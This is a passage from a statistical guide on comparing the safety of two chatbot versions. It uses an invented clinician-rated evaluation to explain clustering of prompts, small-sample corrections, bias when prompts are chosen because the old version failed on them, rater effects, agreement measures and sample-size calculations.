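Qiu's main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many problems with different names and numbers. A small mathematics model attempted every problem 64 times. Qiu then simulated 1,000 evaluations of 100 problems for each design. The designs used fewer and fewer templates but kept the same mix of difficulty.

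| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage with a template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 problems each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 problems each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 problems each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contained the true score, ideally 95%. The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every design, because their formula uses only the number of problems. With ten templates they missed the true score about half the time. (The last column comes from a method that resamples whole templates, discussed below.)

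The correlation between problems from one template was about 0.74. Clinicians' variants of a scenario may be less correlated, because they may differ more than problems with new numbers. But even a small correlation matters if the clusters are large. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.034, yet 40 tasks from two projects gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random.

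In the invented evaluation, writing three more variants of each scenario would double the number of prompts to 120. If $\rho$ stayed at 0.4, the design effect would rise to 3, so the effective sample size would increase only from 33 to 40. With 20 scenarios, it could never exceed 20/0.4 = 50 unrelated prompts, however many variants the clinicians wrote. Writing 20 new scenarios with three prompts each would also bring the total to 120 prompts, but would raise the effective sample size to about 67.

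Variants are useful for other purposes, such as testing whether a version is safe only when the user states the problem openly. They also take less time to write than new scenarios. But the clinicians have to read and rate every response, which takes about as long for a variant as for a new scenario. For comparing two versions, one prompt from each of 60 scenarios would be the best use of their rating time.

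An evaluator can use earlier data to estimate in advance how much clustering will reduce precision. Qiu took a pilot sample of 15 source questions and predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with 10 templates as with 100. On questions outside the pilot, it was 3.52 times as large. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of choosing the pilot, and individual prediction errors ranged from −13% to +16%. With six questions in the pilot, most errors were between −38% and +20%.

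The simple formula would have predicted only $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74} = 2.77$. This was too low because the 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores unusually stable. Qiu's better prediction accounted for this. Clinicians who write new scenarios aren't drawing from a fixed pool, so the simple formula should be adequate for them.

### When there are few scenarios

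The clustered standard error is also an estimate, and it can be a poor one when there are few scenarios. In the invented data, half of the sum under the square root comes from two scenarios, those with totals of −3 and +2. If the clinicians had not happened to write these two, the estimated difference would hardly have changed, but its standard error would have been 6.5 points instead of 8.3, and the result would have looked significant.

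The estimate is also too small on average, because the formula measures deviations from the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true average does. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) shows that this bias, as a fraction of the true variance, shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, where $G$ is the number of clusters. For scenarios of equal size, the variance estimate is too small by a fraction $1/G$, or 5% with 20 scenarios and 20% with five. Multiplying it by $G/(G-1)$ corrects this and raises the standard error in the invented example from 8.3 to 8.5 points.

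The standard error is still uncertain after the bias is removed, and the multiplier of 1.96 does not account for that uncertainty. The usual practice is to take the multiplier from a t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, where $G$ is the number of scenarios. The multiplier is then 2.09 for 20 scenarios and 2.78 for five, regardless of the number of prompts.

If the scenarios differ in size, a single correction factor isn't enough, because a large scenario pulls the average towards itself, which makes its own deviation too small. CR2, a correction Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed in 2002, rescales each scenario's deviations to undo this pull. The jackknife instead leaves out one scenario at a time and records how far the estimate moves. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife usually gives more reliable tests than CR2. For a plain average over scenarios of equal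 size, as in the invented data, both methods give the same 8.5 points as the simple factor.

No number of clusters is always enough to avoid these problems. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the simple factor with a t multiplier can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in others. In simulations they describe, where one of 201 clusters held half the data, tests that should have given a false positive 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time. Evaluators can avoid the worst of these errors by writing the same number of prompts for every scenario.

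Bootstrap methods estimate uncertainty by simulating new data sets from the existing one. The ordinary cluster bootstrap draws whole scenarios at random, with repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. It can only reuse the scenarios the evaluator has, so it also understates the uncertainty when there are few of them. In Qiu's test, its intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, which were split across three levels of difficulty, leaving only three or four per level. On SWE-bench, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects. With one project they never did, because every resample contained that same project.

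The wild cluster bootstrap usually does better. It assumes that the versions don't differ, so each scenario's total could as easily have had the opposite sign. The evaluator flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the overall difference is at least as large as the original. In the invented data, only nine scenarios have a nonzero total, so there are $2^9 = 512$ patterns of signs, few enough to check them all. The original net difference was nine prompts, and 72 patterns give a difference of nine or more in favour of either version, so the p-value is 72/512, or 0.14. Flipping each of the 15 discordant prompts separately, as though they were unrelated, would have given 0.035.

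With very few scenarios, there are too few patterns for the p-value to get very small. Five scenarios allow only 32 patterns, and the real pattern and its mirror image are always among the most extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. Multiplying each total by one of six values, instead of just +1 or −1, largely solves this problem. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) combines the wild bootstrap with the jackknife, and its simulations suggest that this can be much more reliable when clusters are few or unequal.

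Another option is to take $\rho$ from an earlier evaluation and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. When Qiu did this, coverage for the designs with few sources rose to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single project. The earlier data are needed because a handful of scenarios can't show how much scenarios differ from one another. On SWE-bench, the public results of three earlier systems were nearly as useful as those of ten.

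A typical correlation borrowed from other systems can be wrong for a particular one. On SWE-bench, the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most systems. The correction also failed for a different measure, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates. A safety team that counts a prompt as failed if any of 16 responses is unsafe could have the same problem. Qiu also studied only the scores of single systems. To borrow a correlation for a version difference, an evaluator would need an earlier comparison of two versions on similar scenarios, which few teams are likely to have.

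A Bayesian model can include the clustering directly. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests in which each cluster had its own success rate, and found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. Of the methods they tried, only a clustered Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size, though it had an advantage because its structure exactly matched the simulated data. They modeled clustering and pairing separately, so an evaluator with clustered pairs would have to combine the two models.

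For 20 scenarios of equal size, the corrected standard error with a t multiplier is probably good enough, with the wild bootstrap as a check. On the invented data, the two methods give p-values of about 0.10 and 0.14. With fewer than about ten scenarios, different methods can easily lead to different conclusions, and the best remedy is to write more scenarios.

### Prompts chosen because the old version failed

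None of these corrections helps if the choice of prompts favours one version. Safety teams tend to collect prompts on which the current model has failed and then test its replacement on them. In the invented evaluation, the old version was unsafe on 18 prompts and the new one on 6 of those. An evaluator who kept only those 18 would report that the unsafe rate fell from 100% to 33%. If the evaluator instead kept only the 9 prompts on which the new version failed, the rate would appear to rise from 67% to 100%, because the old version was unsafe on 6 of them.

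Part of this is regression to the mean, since an unsafe response can be due to bad luck. *The need to control for regression to the mean* gives the example of patients who seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Many would soon feel better even with a useless treatment, because the worst days are partly bad luck.

Suppose two versions are equally safe, each failing on half of a large set of candidate prompts. The evaluator tries every candidate once on the old version and keeps those that produced an unsafe response. What happens next depends on why the versions fail:

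| Why each version fails half the time | Old and new unsafe rates, reusing the old responses | Old and new unsafe rates, with fresh responses from both |
|---|---|---|
| Every response is a coin toss | 100% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Each always fails on its own half of the prompts, and the halves are unrelated | 100% and 50% | 100% and 50% |
| Both always fail on the same half | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

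In the first row, the unsafe rate would appear to halve even if the new version were an exact copy of the old one. Most real prompts fall between the rows. If the probability of an unsafe response is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the average probability on the kept prompts is two thirds, so an unchanged model's unsafe rate would appear to fall from 100% to 67%.

The first remedy is to discard the old responses and collect new ones from both versions. The new responses also need new ratings, because some prompts will have entered the set only because a rater was unusually strict that day. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtering language tests to keep examples that were hard for a chosen model left a disproportionate number on which human annotators disagreed.

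With fresh responses and ratings, an unchanged model will on average show no improvement. But the prompts still concentrate on the old version's lasting weaknesses and include few of the new version's, so two equally safe versions with different weaknesses will seem to differ greatly in safety (second row of the table).

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured something close to this on BigCodeBench, a programming test. Li had a panel of models attempt every task and kept only the tasks that fewer than half of them solved. With panels of eight, being on the panel lowered a model's score on the kept tasks by 4.05 points when Li scored the same answers that had been used to select the tasks. The penalty was 1.24 points when Li scored the model's answers to a reworded version of the tasks, which had not been used for selection. Across a range of panel sizes,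 31% to 34% of the penalty remained on the reworded tasks. Answers to reworded tasks are not quite the same as fresh responses to the same prompts, and the share could be quite different in a safety test. The penalty was also larger for smaller panels, so it may be larger still when the old version alone is used to select the prompts, since that is a panel of one.

Choosing prompts by how certain models answered them can also favour those models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. That could make those families look safer than others, so the team compared 15 models from those families with three from other families. A developer who tests a new version on prompts that the old one passed biases the comparison against the new version in the same way.

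The second remedy is to choose prompts without reference to either version. Clinicians can write them from cases they have seen, without trying them out on the chatbot. This removes the bias towards either version, provided the clinicians don't already know the old version's habits from using it. It doesn't make the prompts representative of what real users write, and many may be too easy to reveal any difference between the versions. Real conversations from the old version's logs aren't neutral, because after the first message the user is reacting to what the old version wrote.

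An evaluator who needs harder prompts could screen the candidates with a third model that is unrelated to the two versions. In Li's study, when half the panel came from one family of models, other models in that family lost 0.66 points even though they were not on the panel. An earlier release of the same chatbot would be a bad choice because it probably shares more weaknesses with the old version than with the new one.

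Screening with both versions, keeping every prompt on which either failed, and then collecting fresh responses can still mislead, even though it treats the two versions alike. Suppose the old version fails half the time on every prompt, while the new one always fails on half the prompts and never on the rest. Both are unsafe 50% of the time overall. On the kept prompts, the old version would be unsafe 50% of the time and the new one 67%, because prompts on which a version fails consistently are more likely to be kept.

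Prompts that exposed past failures, such as those in OpenAI's mental-health tests, still belong in a safety evaluation meant to check whether the developer has fixed those failures. If the evaluator collects new responses from both versions, these prompts can support the claim that the new version is safer where the old one used to fail. To claim that it is safer in general, the evaluator needs prompts from another source and should report the difference between versions separately for each source.

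## Using expert raters

The calculations so far have taken the panel verdicts in the invented evaluation as given. Three clinicians produced those verdicts, and their individual ratings differ:

| | Old version unsafe | New version unsafe | Version difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 17 of 60 | 12 of 60 | −8 points |
| Clinician B | 19 of 60 | 9 of 60 | −17 points |
| Clinician C | 20 of 60 | 8 of 60 | −20 points |
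| Majority | 18 of 60 | 9 of 60 | −15 points |

All three found the new version safer, but C saw more than twice as much improvement as A did. A panel of clinicians like A would have reported a smaller difference between the versions from the same responses.

### Running the rating

Ideally, every rater judges both versions' responses to the same prompts without knowing which version wrote which response. Raters see the responses one at a time, in random order, and judge them against a written rubric. The evaluator also includes some responses twice.

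If one panel rates the old version and another rates the new one, any difference in harshness between the panels gets counted as a difference between the versions. Suppose the percentage of responses labeled unsafe varies between clinicians rating the same responses, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of three clinicians then has a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and the difference between two such panels has a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Two identical versions could easily look 8 points apart. If the same clinicians rate both versions, their overall harshness cancels out.

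Hiding the version's name keeps raters from favouring the one they expect to be better, but a response's style can still reveal the version. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked six senior British diabetes specialists to answer 144 patients' questions about their glucose readings, 12 for each of 12 cases. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three specialists then rated each of the 288 answers without being told who wrote it, and nobody rated their own.

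The raters also guessed the source of each answer and were right in 80.7% of ratings, which is not surprising because the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73. Two versions of one chatbot are probably harder to tell apart, but one may use more lists or always end with the same paragraph about crisis lines. An evaluator can also ask for guesses, remove product names and standardise the formatting. Shortening or rewording the responses would go too far, because length and wording also affect users. A high rate of correct guesses doesn't prove bias, since raters may guess that the better response came from the newer version.

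Raters often become stricter or more lenient as they work. If they rate all of the old version's responses first, that change will look like a difference between the versions. Mixing the responses in random order protects against this. Rating one response at a time also helps, because a mediocre response can seem safe next to a terrible one.

Without a rubric, each rater decides alone what counts as unsafe. The rubric should settle predictable disputes, such as whether leaving out a crisis line is enough to make a response unsafe. The evaluator can test the rubric on responses from a third model and then keep it unchanged. Guo and colleagues clarified two of their criteria for the raters during the review. That was sensible, but ratings from before and after such a change may follow different standards.

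Showing a rater some responses twice helps check whether the rater is consistent. In the invented evaluation, the evaluator could repeat 12 of the 120 responses near the end. If a clinician changed the verdict on two of them, the estimated inconsistency rate would be 17%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 48%. Twelve repeats can therefore reveal only large inconsistencies, although combining the three clinicians' repeats would help. If most of the changes are from safe to unsafe, the raters have probably become stricter.

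### Why more prompts can't replace more raters

Even when the same people rate both versions blind, a rater-by-version effect can remain. Suppose clinician A believes that every response to a distressed user should mention a crisis line, and the new version mentions one less often. A will be harsher on the new version than clinicians B and C are, across all prompts. With another thousand prompts, we would measure A's opinion more precisely, but it would be no more typical of clinicians.

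The variance of the estimated version difference $\hat D$ shows this. If $r$ raters judge $k$ responses from each version to each of $n$ unrelated prompts, and the evaluator averages all the ratings, then approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nkr}$$

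Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance of the difference between versions. The prompt and response terms are the two parts of Miller's formula. The rater term comes from the rater-by-version effect, and the residual term covers raters' inconsistency and their reactions to particular responses. Every term except the rater term contains $n$.

If raters' own version differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, three raters leave a standard error of at least $6/\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.5 points, however many prompts there are. Here is what that would mean for the invented evaluation, starting from the standard error of 8.5 points calculated for 20 scenarios:

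| Scenarios (three prompts each) | Standard error without the rater term | With three raters | With twelve raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The last column leaves out the small extra gain from having more ratings of each response. With 20 scenarios, the choice of scenarios matters far more than the choice of raters. With 200 scenarios and a panel of three, the rater term makes up most of the variance.

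The evaluator would also have to estimate the 6 points, and three raters are too few to do that well. The version differences of A, B and C happen to have a standard deviation of 6 points, but the raters' disagreements over individual responses would produce a spread of about 5 points by chance, even if no rater favoured a version. If the rater term were the only term left, the t multiplier for three raters would be 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval would extend 15 points either side of the estimate. With six raters, it would extend about 6 points.

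An evaluator can drop the rater term by limiting the claim to these three clinicians, just as fixing the prompts removes the prompt term. Few readers would be interested in that claim, because they want to know what competent clinicians in general would think. Guo and colleagues allowed for some raters being harsher overall, but not for raters differing in how much better they found the chatbot. They estimated the chatbot's advantage at 0.78 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. Another six specialists could plausibly give a result outside that range.

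Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers tested whether their results would hold for other participants but not for other words. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that a test that allows for chance variation in only the participants or only the words can, in extreme cases, give at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

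Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give variance formulas for many such designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. Their formula for participants who judge every item under both conditions matches the one above, except that it has no separate response term. With one response per prompt, variation between responses is part of the prompt term. They also show that if the sample of either participants or items stays small, enlarging the other usually raises power only up to a limit below 100%. Safety evaluators tend to have too few raters, whereas psychologists tend to have too few items. Studies in one field of psychology averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

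Radiologists use the same design, called a multi-reader multi-case study, to compare two kinds of scan. Several radiologists interpret both kinds of scan for the same patients, and the analysis treats the radiologists as well as the patients as samples.

### Should every rater see every prompt?

In a crossed design, every rater judges every prompt. In a split design, each prompt goes to only one or a few of the raters, who still judge both versions' responses to it. If three clinicians can each rate 120 responses, a crossed design covers 60 prompts, and a split design with one rater per prompt covers 180.

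Judd and colleagues show that the split design is always more powerful for the same workload per person, because it includes more items. In this example, the prompt term falls to a third of its value, while the rater term stays the same because there are still three raters.

A fully split design also has disadvantages, because no panel verdict corrects one clinician's mistake and the evaluator can't measure agreement. A reasonable compromise is to have every clinician rate the same 20 prompts and to divide the rest at random. If the clinicians chose their own prompts, a suicide specialist might take all those about suicide, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether a larger difference between the versions on that topic was real or came from the specialist being unusually strict.

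Whatever the split, the same person should judge both responses to a prompt. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested this with professional translators who had marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems. Three translators had rated each of 181 documents. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often every significant difference in one study pointed the same way in another. For English to German, this happened roughly twice as often when the same rater judged all the translations of a document as when translations were assigned freely.

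### More prompts or more ratings of each

Riley and colleagues also compared rating each document once with rating half as many documents twice, keeping the total number of ratings fixed. Rating more documents once consistently gave more stable rankings.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, often found the opposite. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of offensive or toxic comments and used it to generate human ratings and the outputs of two models, one slightly worse than the other. They then kept the total number of ratings fixed and varied the number of ratings per item. When they scored each model by its average distance from the mean human rating, more ratings per item made the difference easier to detect, in some cases up to 100 per item. When they only counted how often each model came closer, it was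 better to have more items.

These results are compatible because the studies estimated different things. If the aim is to match the mean human rating of each comment, the evaluator needs to know that mean accurately. If the ratings of one comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of three ratings will typically be off by about 0.6 points, which would hide a difference of 0.1 between two models. To estimate the difference between two versions, the evaluator doesn't need an accurate score for each prompt, because errors on individual prompts partly cancel in the average.

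The variance formula gives the same answer as Riley and colleagues. For a fixed total number of ratings and one response per prompt, the residual term stays constant, and the prompt and response terms shrink as the number of prompts grows. (Homan and colleagues also increased the number of outputs from each model along with the number of human ratings, so some of the benefit they found may come from the extra outputs.)

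Their simulator also treated each rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave which rating. In one of their data sets, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. They compared a simulated model that answered as the raters did with one that had 30% of its answers scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. In a set of toxic comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

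The best number of ratings per item also varied. For accuracy, which compares majority labels, it was 40 for the conversation data set and one for the toxic comment data set.

Adding raters is a separate choice from adding ratings per prompt, although people in this debate often treat the two as one. Twelve clinicians could each rate a quarter of the prompts, giving every response three ratings. This would require the same number of ratings as having three clinicians rate every prompt, but would cut the rater term to a quarter. Riley and colleagues could not test this benefit because all their simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators. Recruiting and training twelve clinicians takes more work, so the best way to spend a fixed budget also depends on those costs.

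### Measuring agreement

Clinicians A and B gave the same verdict on 103 of the 120 responses, or 86%. That sounds good, but they would have agreed on many responses by chance, since both rated most of them safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater had handed out the same number of verdicts at random. A rated 29 responses unsafe and B rated 28, so

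$$p_e = \frac{29 \times 28 + 91 \times 92}{120^2} = 0.64, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.64}{1 - 0.64} \approx 0.61$$

Kappa depends heavily on how common unsafe responses are. Suppose two raters each call 5 of 100 responses unsafe, and only 2 responses are called unsafe by both. They agree on 94% of the responses, but kappa is only 0.37. The same raters could get a much higher kappa on a harder set of prompts that produces more unsafe responses.

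Krippendorff's alpha also works for more than two raters, for missing ratings and for scales on which some disagreements are larger than others:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For safe-or-unsafe ratings, $D_o$ is the share of disagreeing pairs among ratings of the same response, and $D_e$ is the share expected if pairs were drawn at random from all the ratings. In the invented evaluation, the three clinicians split on 26 of the 120 responses. Each split produces two disagreeing pairs out of three, so $D_o$ is 52/360, or 0.14. $D_e$ is 0.36, and alpha is 0.60.

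Researchers often use the intraclass correlation to measure how well raters agree when they score on a scale. In the diabetes study, it was 0.27 for a single specialist's overall quality score and 0.53 for the average of three. For clinical accuracy, it was only 0.09 and 0.22. Raters also agreed less when the analysis included only the chatbot's answers (0.15) or only the specialists' answers (0.05), so some of the overall agreement came from a shared view that the chatbot's answers were better.

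None of these statistics measures the rater-by-version effect. Raters can disagree about many individual responses and still agree on which version is safer. In the translation data, the average correlation between two raters' rankings of the English-to-Chinese systems was 0.29 for a single document and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. The English-to-German raters agreed more on single documents (0.40) but less over all shared documents (0.69). An evaluator should therefore report each rater's own version difference, as in the first table of this section, alongside kappa or alpha.

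### When raters agree but are wrong

Agreement among raters also doesn't establish validity, which is whether their verdicts are correct. Three clinicians can agree that a response is safe because they all overlooked a dangerous drug interaction. A detailed rubric can raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate, for example if it requires raters to mark any response that lists a crisis line as safe.

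Two numbers describe how often a panel is right. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the panel calls unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it calls safe. If a version's true unsafe rate is $p$, the panel will on average report

$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Subtracting this rate for the old version from the rate for the new one gives

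$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the factor is 0.7, so a true fall of 21 points appears as a fall of 15 points. If the raters in the invented evaluation were this accurate, its unsafe rates of 30% and 15% would correspond to true rates of about 29% and 7%, and the new version would have cut unsafe responses by three quarters instead of half.

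The evaluator could correct the observed difference by dividing it by 0.7, but the interval would widen in the same proportion, so the result would be no more significant. The correction also requires knowing the panel's sensitivity and specificity. Estimating these requires responses whose true status is known, which are hard to find for open-ended conversations.

The formula assumes that the panel makes errors at the same rate for both versions. Suppose both are truly unsafe on 30% of prompts, but the new version writes so warmly that the panel catches only 60% of its unsafe responses, compared with 80% of the old version's. With a specificity of 0.9 for both, the observed unsafe rates would be 31% for the old version and 25% for the new one. The new version would seem 6 percentage points safer even though the two are equally safe, and with enough prompts this false difference would become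 statistically significant. Adding raters who respond to warmth in the same way would not remove it.

### Combining the ratings

The version difference can also depend on how the evaluator turns three ratings into one verdict. These are the results of three possible rules for the same invented ratings:

| The response counts as unsafe if | Old version | New version | Version difference |
|---|---|---|---|
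| At least one clinician calls it unsafe | 27 (45%) | 15 (25%) | −20 points |
| At least two do | 18 (30%) | 9 (15%) | −15 points |
| All three do | 11 (18%) | 5 (8%) | −10 points |

The evaluator should choose the rule for combining ratings before seeing the data. Counting a response as unsafe if any clinician objects may make sense when a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, but it gives the strictest clinician a lot of influence.

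Majority voting corrects isolated mistakes. If three raters each had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 and made errors independently, their majority vote would reach about 0.90 and 0.97. In practice the improvement is smaller, because raters tend to miss the same subtle problems. Majority voting also treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict.

Averaging keeps that information by scoring each response as the share of raters who called it unsafe. In the invented data, the average falls from 31% to 16%, again a difference of −15 points. The variance formula also applies directly to averages, but only roughly to majority votes.

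In adjudication, the raters discuss the responses they disagreed on, or another expert decides. This works well for simple oversights, such as a rater missing a sentence. But a confident rater can dominate a discussion, and a single adjudicator would decide 26 of the 120 invented responses, so their preferences could matter more than anyone else's. The adjudicator should also be blind to the model version, and the evaluator should keep the original ratings.

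Experts sometimes disagree because they follow different rules or accept different risks, not because one of them made a mistake. In the diabetes study, 15 of the 23 safety flags that raters explained in writing were about whether a patient's weight qualified them for a GLP-1 drug under the rules of Britain's National Health Service. The same advice might be acceptable in another country. An evaluator can settle such cases by naming the guideline that raters should apply. If no guideline exists, reporting that two of three clinicians objected is more honest than presenting the majority's view as fact.

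### Preferred is not the same as safer

A rater's preference between two responses can reflect many things besides safety, though raters might find it easier to pick the better response than to decide whether each one is unsafe. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices between two responses on MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare language models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. The clinicians also scored the responses from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

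In about 5,200 comparisons with complete data, the preferred answer scored no higher than the other on harmlessness in 46% of cases and on accuracy in 39%. Most of these were ties. The preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in only 4% of comparisons and on accuracy in only 2%, so clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered more harmful. But in a fifth of all comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

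Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted their choices slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did, although the two sets of features overlap. The most preferred model received negative scores for harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7% for the second most preferred. Part of that gap may exist because the models did not all answer the same prompts.

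Similarly, the specialists in the diabetes study rated the chatbot's answers much higher than their colleagues', especially for empathy, but raised about as many safety concerns about each. They flagged a major concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each, and a minor one in 40 ratings of the chatbot's answers and 42 of the specialists'. If the raters had only chosen the better answer, the chatbot would probably have won easily, and a reader could have mistaken that for evidence that it was safer.

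## How large the evaluation must be

The invented evaluation has so far used 60 prompts, an arbitrary number. An evaluator should first decide how large a difference matters and then calculate how many prompts are needed to detect that difference. If 60 is the limit, the evaluator can use the same calculation to find how small a difference 60 prompts can detect, preferably before anyone starts rating.

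### The sample-size formula

For a paired comparison of versions A and B, Miller gives the number of independent prompts as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the true version difference that the study should detect, $\alpha$ is the chance of a false positive, and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real difference. The two $z$ values, which depend on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 0.84 for 80% power. If the true difference is 1.96 standard errors from zero, about half of all studies will get a significant result. For 80% of studies to get one, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero. The square of the sum of the two $z$ values is 7.85.

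The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the two versions' probabilities of an unsafe verdict. If both versions tend to fail on the same prompts, this difference varies little and $\omega^2$ is small, so pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variance from sampling a single response, and $K$ is the number of responses each version gives to each prompt.

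Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. In one of Miller's examples, with no sampling noise and $\omega^2 = 1/9$, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

If the number of prompts is fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable difference:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

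Miller applies this to a test of 198 questions, with $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and both $\sigma^2$ terms equal to 1/6. With ten responses per question from each model instead of one, the minimum detectable difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Infinitely many responses would still leave it at about 6.6 points, because more responses do not reduce $\omega^2$.

Marking ten responses per question takes little effort when a program does it, but three clinicians would have to give 11,880 ratings instead of 1,188. Spreading those 11,880 ratings over 1,980 questions, with one response each, would lower the minimum detectable difference to about 4 points, but someone would have to write 1,782 more questions.

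### How many prompts the invented evaluation needed

Suppose the new version is truly 15 points safer and a quarter of prompts are discordant, 20% in favour of the new version and 5% in favour of the old. Each prompt's difference is then −1, 0 or +1, with a variance of $0.25 - 0.15^2 = 0.2275$. With one response per prompt, this is the whole bracket in Miller's formula, and

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.2275}{0.15^2} \approx 80$$

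The formula for two unrelated sets of prompts would have given about 120 prompts for each version. Software may use that formula by default. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates power with a two-proportion formula, but also offers a simulation that lets the user specify how many items are hard or easy for both models.

The 80 prompts have to be independent. With three prompts per scenario and a design effect of 1.8, the evaluator needs 144 prompts in 48 scenarios. The actual study had 60 prompts in 20 scenarios, equivalent to about 33 independent prompts. It had about 44% power to detect a 15-point improvement, and its minimum detectable difference was about 23 points. An evaluator who ignored the clustering would have calculated 68% power and a minimum detectable difference of 17 points.

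Even 48 scenarios are enough only for a claim about these three clinicians. If the difference between versions varies across raters with a standard deviation of 6 points, as assumed earlier, a claim about clinicians in general requires 82 scenarios with three raters, or 54 with twelve. The figure for three raters is still optimistic, because three people give a poor estimate of how much raters differ.

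### Ruling out a 5-point loss

For non-inferiority, $\delta$ is the distance between the true difference and the margin. If the versions are equally safe and the margin is 5 points, $\delta$ is 5 points and the study needs about 785 independent prompts. If the new version is truly 15 points safer, $\delta$ is 20 points and 45 prompts are enough.

An equivalence study has to rule out both a loss and a gain. Even when the versions are equal, the estimate can fall too far in either direction, so the 20% chance of failure is split between the two. The calculation therefore uses $z_{\beta/2}$ (1.28) instead of $z_\beta$ (0.84). The study then needs about 856 prompts if each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, or 1,051 if the rate is 2.5%.

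The table uses a significance level of 2.5% per side, 80% power, a 5-point margin and a quarter of prompts discordant. A dash means no number of prompts would give 80% power.

| True version difference | Superiority | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 points | 80 | 45 | – |
| −5 points | 778 | 195 | – |
| −2 points | 4,898 | 400 | 2,177 |
| 0 | – | 785 | 1,051 |
| +2 points | – | 2,177 | 2,177 |

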